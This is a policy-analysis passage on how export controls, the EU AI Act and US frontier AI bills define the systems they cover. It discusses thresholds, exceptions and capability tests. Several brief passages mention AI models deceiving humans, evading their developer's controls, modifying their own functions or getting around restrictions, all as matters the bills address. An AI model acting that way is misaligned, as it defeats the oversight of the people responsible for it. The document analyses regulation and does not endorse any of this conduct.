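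Security companies still objected that the definition described ordinary defensive work. Antivirus programs monitor other programs by "hooking" into them and modifying them, and Symantec and FireEye argued that the definition could therefore cover their products, according to Lawfare's *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools*. Just Security doubted that governments could write rules that covered FinFisher but not automatic updaters, which also deliver new code to someone else's machine.

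The control on technology worried researchers more. Someone who finds a flaw in a phone usually proves it by writing an exploit, code that uses the flaw to break in. Explaining that exploit to a manufacturer in another country could count as exporting the technology for developing intrusion software. Katie Moussouris runs the security firm Luta Security and advised the US government on reform. In The Parallax's *Uncertain future for Wassenaar ‘cyberweapons’ agreement under Trump*, she called the aim "noble" but warned that the wording stopped defenders from exchanging information they needed.

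In May 2015 BIS proposed American rules that would have made this worse. They had no licence exception for security research, and officials would have refused licences by default for tools that exploited undisclosed flaws. Learn Export Compliance's *Cyber surveillance export control reform in the United States* describes the "deluge" of comments that followed. Many came from people who supported the rules' purpose. The joint submission published by the digital rights group EFF (2015) gave evidence that repressive governments had used such tools to abuse human rights, and recommended ways to narrow the rule. BIS never put the proposal into force.

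Some researchers changed their behaviour anyway. HP withdrew that year from a phone-hacking contest in Tokyo, and the organiser said HP's lawyers had spent more than $1 million on the new controls. A student at Northumbria University in England left some exploits out of his published dissertation, partly because of the rules. These are anecdotes, and security research did not collapse in the EU, which had applied the Wassenaar text since the end of 2014. BIS's broad reading of the control caused part of the trouble.

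In December 2017 Wassenaar members amended the text. The control on technology no longer applies to "vulnerability disclosure", meaning reporting a flaw to those responsible for fixing it or analysing it with them, or to "cyber incident response", meaning exchanging information needed to deal with an attack. Members also exempted software that only installs updates with the owner's permission, and they replaced the broad wording on operating and communicating with intrusion software with "command and control". Grooten (2017), in *Vulnerability disclosure and botnet takedown not to be hindered by Wassenaar Arrangement*, welcomed the result for both people who report flaws and those who dismantle botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers. But the exceptions depend on who receives the information, so a researcher who sends an exploit to a foreign colleague only so that both can learn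 from it is not clearly covered by either, unless they publish it.

The United States finally adopted the controls through an interim rule in October 2021, together with a licence exception called Authorized Cybersecurity Exports, which took effect in March 2022. The exception lets sellers export the controlled tools to most countries without an individual licence. Sellers lose it if they know or have reason to know that someone will use a tool on a computer system without its owner's permission. The exception is much narrower for customers in China and certain other countries, but it still covers private-sector vulnerability disclosure and sales to some favoured customers, including civil hospitals, banks and insurers. A security firm therefore has to check the tool, the country, the customer and the use before relying on the exception.

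The control has had some effect on the spyware firms it was meant for. Italy revoked the broad export licence of the spyware firm Hacking Team in 2016, after leaked emails revealed its customers. In 2023 German prosecutors charged four former FinFisher managers with selling spyware to Turkey's intelligence service without a licence. But Hacking Team had been selling with its government's approval, and redrafting the definition would not have changed that.

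### Encryption in medical products

Export lists also cover strong encryption, which scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. An insulin pump that sends readings to a doctor uses encryption to protect the patient's privacy. The American list therefore excludes products "specially designed" for medical use from its encryption category, even if they contain an encryption item that the category would otherwise cover.

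Manufacturers apply the clause themselves, by showing that they designed the product for treating patients. Under a general US note on medical equipment, designing a product for medical treatment does not include designing it for medical research. A hospital's infusion pump therefore qualifies, but a recorder built for drug trials may have to rely on another exemption, such as the one for mass-market products. The encryption chip does not qualify when sold alone.

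An exception for a finished product is safest when the product's sensitive part is worth little outside it. The clause exempting pacemakers does little harm because nobody would buy them to get at their encryption, which is available more cheaply elsewhere. Exempting rescue drones would be riskier, because their thermal cameras are easy to remove and reuse.

### Loopholes and delays

Campaigners fear that governments will stretch exceptions until little of the rule remains. Verfassungsblog's *AI Act and the Prohibition of Real-Time Biometric Identification* (2024) criticises the vagueness of a "targeted" police search and warns that the Act may end up widening the use of face recognition. In March 2025 Hungary extended police face recognition to petty offences, including attending a banned demonstration. *New biometric surveillance laws in Hungary*, by the digital rights network EDRi, argues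 that this breaches the ban. The Act's exceptions do not come close to covering attendance at a demonstration, so whether Hungary is in breach depends largely on whether its system is live. The Act does not ban searches of recorded footage, though it counts a search after a short delay as live.

Some of the larger gaps are in the ban's definition. The ban does not cover a shopping centre that uses live face recognition on its own account to find shoplifters, because this is not law enforcement, though data protection law may prohibit it. If the police entrust the same search to the shopping centre, the ban applies and no exception permits the search. Judges who review police requests cannot stop the private search because it is never submitted to them.

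The evidence that exceptions come too late is stronger. Security researchers waited four years for the Wassenaar amendments, and American exporters waited until 2022 for a usable licence exception. Where an exception needs a national law, EDRi's *How to fight Biometric Mass Surveillance after the AI Act* treats the delay as useful, because police use is in effect banned until parliament acts, and campaigners can press it to refuse. But the delay also stops police from using the technology to search for abducted children.

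There is little evidence yet about how officials use the Act's exceptions or punish their abuse. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reports that no authority had announced any enforcement of the bans a year after they took effect. Each year, national authorities must report how many live searches judges or independent authorities authorised and refused, and the Commission must publish the totals. A country with hundreds of approvals and almost no refusals would deserve a closer look, although police who apply only in strong cases would produce the same figures.

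## Combining the lines: the same three systems under each regime

A company that sells a search drone may have to check it against the AI Act, two or more export lists and perhaps one day a treaty. The table applies each regime to the three example systems, using the flying version of the cargo vehicle.

| System | CCW text, paragraph 25 | EU AI Act | Export controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search drone | Not covered, because it has no weapon. If it drops grenades on people it selects itself, covered by capability, and the elements would restrict or prohibit its use | Probably covered by purpose, if it chooses whom to help first. Safety duties from December 2027 | Covered by its camera and, in the EU, by its stability in wind. Licence |
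| Cargo drone | Not covered, because it has no weapon. If it carries explosives and searches for targets, covered by capability | Route planning not covered, because it is not a listed purpose | Covered in the EU by its flight time. Licence, though US sellers now need one for only a few countries |
| Triage software | Not covered, because it has no weapon | Covered by purpose. Safety duties from December 2027, or August 2028 if it is a medical device | On no list. Licence only if the seller knows of a forbidden end use |

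The search drone's cell under the AI Act is the most surprising. The European Commission exempts software that only shows a commander where casualties are, but this drone picks a person, flies there and drops medicine. If there are ten casualties and one packet, that choice is triage. The triage software could fall outside the Act if doctors wrote its table of points by hand, because it might then not be an AI system.

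The regimes also leave a gap. Suppose an army buys the search drone, leaves it unarmed and uses it to find people for a mortar crew to fire at. The AI Act does not apply because the use is exclusively military, and paragraph 25 does not apply because soldiers choose each target. Export controls apply only if the drone crosses a border. Humanitarian law still governs the attack, but none of the three regimes requires anyone to test whether the software can tell soldiers from civilians.

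Wrongly covering a system means extra documents under the AI Act and a delay under export controls, but a treaty that prohibited the wrong weapon could leave a ship without its defence against missiles. Over-inclusion is therefore much more tolerable in the AI Act than in a treaty.

### A cheap filter and then a closer look

One way to limit both kinds of error is to put a simple test before a detailed one. The EU does this with general-purpose models by presuming systemic risk based on training compute and letting the developer try to rebut the presumption. Caputo (2025) defends compute as a first test for much the same reasons as Heim and Koessler, and also because it keeps the burden on a few large companies and off users. The case weakens, as Caputo warns, when developers make more of their progress after initial training.

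An example with invented figures shows how the position of the first test matters. Suppose a country's companies receive 10,000 foreign orders for drones a year, and 100 come from buyers who will arm them. Orders for drones above a certain flight time go to licensing officers, who ask who the buyer is and what the drone is for. The officers refuse 80% of the bad orders they see and, by mistake, 4% of the good ones. All other orders ship without review, so:

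bad orders that get through = 100 − 0.8 × bad orders reviewed

good orders refused = 0.04 × good orders reviewed

| Flight time that triggers a review | Bad orders reviewed | Good orders reviewed | Bad orders that get through | Good orders refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | 20 | 200 | 84 | 8 |
| 1 hour | 60 | 1,500 | 52 | 60 |
| 30 minutes | 90 | 5,000 | 28 | 200 |
| None (officers review everything) | 100 | 9,900 | 20 | 396 |

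Lowering the threshold from three hours to one stops 32 more bad orders and blocks 52 more good ones, or about 1.6 good orders for each bad one. The next step, to 30 minutes, blocks about six good orders for each bad one it stops, and reviewing everything blocks about 25. A government that thinks one armed delivery is as bad as ten refused good orders should choose 30 minutes. The search drone, which flies for 40 minutes, would then join a queue of more than 5,000 orders, whereas it would ship at once with a one-hour threshold.

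The second stage is the main protection for good uses. An outright ban on exporting drones that fly for an hour or more would let 40 bad orders through instead of 52, but it would block 1,500 good orders instead of 60.

These results assume that officers stay equally careful however many orders they review. Suppose they can review only 2,000 orders properly, and that when they have more, they catch 60% of the bad ones and wrongly refuse 8% of the good ones. With a 30-minute threshold, 46 bad orders would then get through and 400 good ones would be refused. Compared with the one-hour threshold, this would stop six more bad orders but refuse 340 more good ones.

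The main objection to a filter is that buyers who know the threshold can order just below it. If half of the 60 bad buyers above the one-hour threshold switched to drones that fly for 55 minutes, 76 bad orders would get through, and officers would still refuse 60 good ones. Nvidia similarly, though openly, designed its H20 chip to stay below US export thresholds. Catch-all rules can stop some of the orders below the threshold, but only when the seller knows enough to be suspicious.

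### American laws and bills

Legislators in the United States have tried several other designs since 2025, mostly for the most advanced models.

| Law or bill | What brings a developer or model within it | Consequence | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Training compute, plus revenue for the fuller duties | Publish safety information and report incidents | In force |
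| RAISE Act (New York) | The same | Similar | Due to take effect in January 2027 |
| Great American AI Act | Status as a frontier developer and revenue above $50 million | Publish safety plans, if revenue exceeds $500 million | Draft that led to the FRONTIER Act |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Advanced AI, which independent organisations test | Government can block dangerous models | Proposed |
| MONITOR Act | Advanced AI, which independent organisations test | Approval needed before release | Proposed |
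| SAFE AI Act | Advanced AI, which government evaluators test | Meet federal safety standards | Discussion draft |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Superhuman ability, or any one of six "precursor" traits | Ban, with prison for offenders | Proposed |

### Broad scope and light duties

The state laws cover every model above their compute threshold, whether or not anyone thinks it dangerous, but they impose only light duties. American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that Illinois has enacted a law of the same type. The best argument for this design is that a wrongly covered developer loses little, while the public learns how companies handle risk. The design is also politically easier. Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that bills from California, New York and Michigan all included a duty to publish a safety plan and put less emphasis on liability than an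 earlier Californian bill. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on such plans.

The definitions still matter. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act in June 2026. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes, among other differences from the state laws, that the draft excluded any developer with revenue of $50 million or less, whereas California and New York use revenue only to decide which developers are "large" and have extra duties. A start-up well below $50 million can still train a powerful model. At $3 an hour for each H200 chip, 10^26 operations cost about $250 million, which investors may pay long before the company sells anything.

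The state laws also count a risk as catastrophic only if the deaths, injuries or damage would come from a "single incident". The draft had no such limit, so it could have covered a model that helped thieves empty thousands of bank accounts over a year. Under the draft, a safety incident could be reportable even if nobody was harmed. But unlike the state laws, the draft left out cases in which a model uses deception to evade its developer's controls.

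If federal and state definitions differ, a developer's obligations depend on whether federal law overrides state law. The draft became the FRONTIER Act in July, and the Foundation for American Innovation explained that the act's rules on auditing, incident reporting and risk disclosure would take precedence over new state laws. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Trahan's revised version no longer overrides stronger state laws. A developer outside the federal definition would then still have to check California's.

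Under light duties, a company can publish an honest safety plan and still release a dangerous model. Legislators might also keep the broad scope and make the duties heavier. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) illustrates this second danger with a Texas bill, HB 1709. It would have required developers, distributors and business users to write risk plans and impact assessments for any AI that had a "material impact" on access to services such as healthcare and banking, or to opportunities such as jobs. The bill counted small intermediate choices as decisions, so an employer who advertised a vacancy on social media might have needed an impact assessment because the site's algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement.

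Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a small business in this position, which weakens the example, because by their own account the bill did not cover small businesses. A larger employer would have had the problem, though. If a crowded ward used bed-planning software to choose whom to send home, HB 1709 would plausibly have covered that use, whatever purpose the manual gave, which is a useful protection that the AI Act does not provide. Texas legislators abandoned the bill in March 2025 and then passed a much narrower law, which, among other things, bans developing or deploying AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully.

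### Lists that officials revise on a schedule

Drafters can also assume a definition will become outdated and plan to replace it. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether legislators should update the definitions in SB 53. Companies know when changes may come, as they do with the scheduled limits for chip factories, but legislators don't have to forecast the technology.

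Annual revision is slow for AI. If the computation needed for a given level of performance still halves every eight months, as researchers estimated for 2012 to 2023, it falls to about a third in a year. Legislators may also be slow to act on a recommendation.

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that revising a threshold does not help if the quantity it measures has become a worse guide to risk. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, also used a threshold of 10^26 operations. Critics expected cheaper computing to push ordinary models over it, so legislators added a condition that the computation must cost at least $100 million. That addressed the risk of covering too many models, but the bill would almost certainly have missed OpenAI's o1-mini, a small reasoning model from the same year that beat many larger ones at coding and mathematics.

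Even the definition of training compute needs regular revision. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether it should include the computation a developer uses to generate artificial training data, or to repeat part of a run that crashed. If a model keeps learning after release, all the computation its users consume might count. They also imagine a covered model that discovers a more efficient design, which the developer then uses to train a successor below the threshold. Officials would have to decide whether the successor is covered too. If two states decided differently, one state's law could cover a model that the other's does not.

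### Testing for dangerous abilities

Officials could base a model's legal status on tests of what it can do, instead of revising a proxy. They might check whether it can break into a protected computer or give a novice useful help with a biological weapon. This is attractive because it would cover a small model with a dangerous ability and leave out a huge harmless one.

Ball and Ramakrishnan think dangerous abilities are a bad basis for deciding whether a law applies at all. Researchers disagree about which abilities are dangerous and how to measure them. Many of these abilities would appear during training, when they are hardest to assess. Above all, if the law covers a developer only once someone finds a dangerous ability, the developer has a reason not to look. The public depends heavily on developers for this information, so such a rule could leave regulators knowing less than before.

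The three proposals from the end of 2026 mostly avoid that incentive by making testing a duty. As Hashim and colleagues describe them, all three would have a new regulator in the Commerce Department set up evaluations of advanced AI, and would let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, goes furthest by having government evaluators inside the companies test models before any deployment, including internal use.

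The SAFE AI Act would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department body, require companies to limit how fast their models' abilities grow or how many resources they put into developing them. This is an unusual use of a capability measure because it regulates the rate of change as well as the level.

But testing needs some other line first, because officials cannot evaluate every spreadsheet and must decide which models count as advanced. They also need enough skilled evaluators, since a test reveals only the abilities the testers manage to draw out. Timing is another difficulty, because most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately.

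### The precursor traits

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, defines a crime by what an AI system can do. An early summary from Sanders's office defined superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Under the first test, the summary also included systems that "can easily be modified" to pass it. That wording addresses hidden or disabled functions, which paragraph 25 leaves unsettled.

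The bill would also ban systems that are not superintelligent. According to *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), in the libertarian magazine Reason, nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any of six "precursor" characteristics, which the bill defines as those that "could lead to" superintelligence. One is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists others, including a system's capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify its own functions.

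Reason argued that this would outlaw the models that leading companies develop today, and the best evidence comes from the sponsors' own press release. It described current models as able to automate research to build smarter AI and to hack into computers by getting around restrictions, which is another listed trait. The Reason article also cites a November estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because the company used AI in its research. It is debatable whether doubling the pace "greatly" accelerates research, but it is harder to dispute that the models "automate" research, since the sponsors used that word themselves.

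Whether this is a drafting error depends on the bill's aim. Sanders and Casar also want to pause advanced AI development until a new federal department has written safety rules, so they may well mean to stop today's frontier models. The bill's precursor list fits other systems much worse. Read literally, it could cover the drug-discovery software that researchers switched to proposing toxic molecules in 2022, although chemists use such software to find medicines. It could also cover a poker program that bluffs, because bluffing deceives humans. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the chemist's intent would matter, but the precursor list has no test of purpose.

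Casar came closest to answering the criticism in September, two months before it was made. According to Roll Call, he said that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and he welcomed the prospect of "medical breakthroughs". His remarks do not resolve the problem, because companies build many medical tools on frontier models that have the listed traits. In November, Casar favoured a "skinny bill" aimed only at recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that repeatedly designs better AI. When an interviewer asked how such a ban would work, he referred to the September bill, which mentions recursive self-improvement once and never defines it.

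Reason also objected that the criminal penalties would apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones. That seems harsh when the traits are so vague, but a ban on intentional violations alone would give developers an incentive not to test their models. A developer that skips a test because it suspects what the result will be is arguably reckless, so penalizing recklessness reduces the incentive that worries Ball and Ramakrishnan.

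In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the cognitive scientist Marcus (2026) accepted that a temporary pause might be necessary and supported an AI agency, but rejected a permanent ban by one country. The precursor list would work better within the arrangement he accepts. The capacity to help design a chemical weapon is a sensible reason for officials to examine a model, and the agency could then approve a drug-discovery program that has it, but that capacity is much too loose a definition for a crime with a sentence of up to 20 years.

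### Covering the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid most of these disputes by regulating companies instead of models. Their sample text covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on certain AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. A covered company would have duties across its whole business.

They compare AI developers with banks. A pill rarely becomes more dangerous because of what its manufacturer does after it leaves the factory, so regulators can approve each drug separately. But a failure inside a bank can make a safe financial product risky overnight, so regulators supervise the bank itself. Similarly, an AI company may let a rival government steal a valuable training method, or fail to screen an employee who sabotages its systems. It may also run hundreds of small models together that are more dangerous as a group than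 any one of them. Regulators who examined models one at a time would miss these risks.

Spending is also fairly easy to check, and it changes more slowly than the technology. A start-up below the threshold would have no duties, and regulators could concentrate on the five to ten American companies that Ball and Ramakrishnan counted at the frontier. SB 53 already does part of this by giving the heaviest duties to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, but research spending is a better indication than revenue of what a company might build.

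The proposal still relies on the other lines to decide which spending counts. Its sample text refers to a technique, "deep neural networks or comparable machine learning architectures". It also tests purpose, by requiring an "express or foreseeable aim" of building models that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks, and capability, by measuring that aim against human cognition. A car company that spends $2 billion on self-driving software would probably not be covered, but if it also trained a general-purpose assistant for its drivers, its accountants would have to divide the budget between the two projects. A threshold as high as $1 billion at least limits such arguments to a handful of companies.

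A more serious objection is that some dangerous models are cheap to train. The 10^24 operations behind the protein model ESM3 would cost about $2.5 million at the same rental price. A company could train dozens of such models without coming near the threshold, even though the 2023 American executive order had set a much lower compute limit for biological models than for other models. Ball and Ramakrishnan leave narrow systems to other laws and don't claim their approach should be the only one. Their trigger would also miss anyone who downloads a large company's published model and removes its safeguards for a few thousand dollars.
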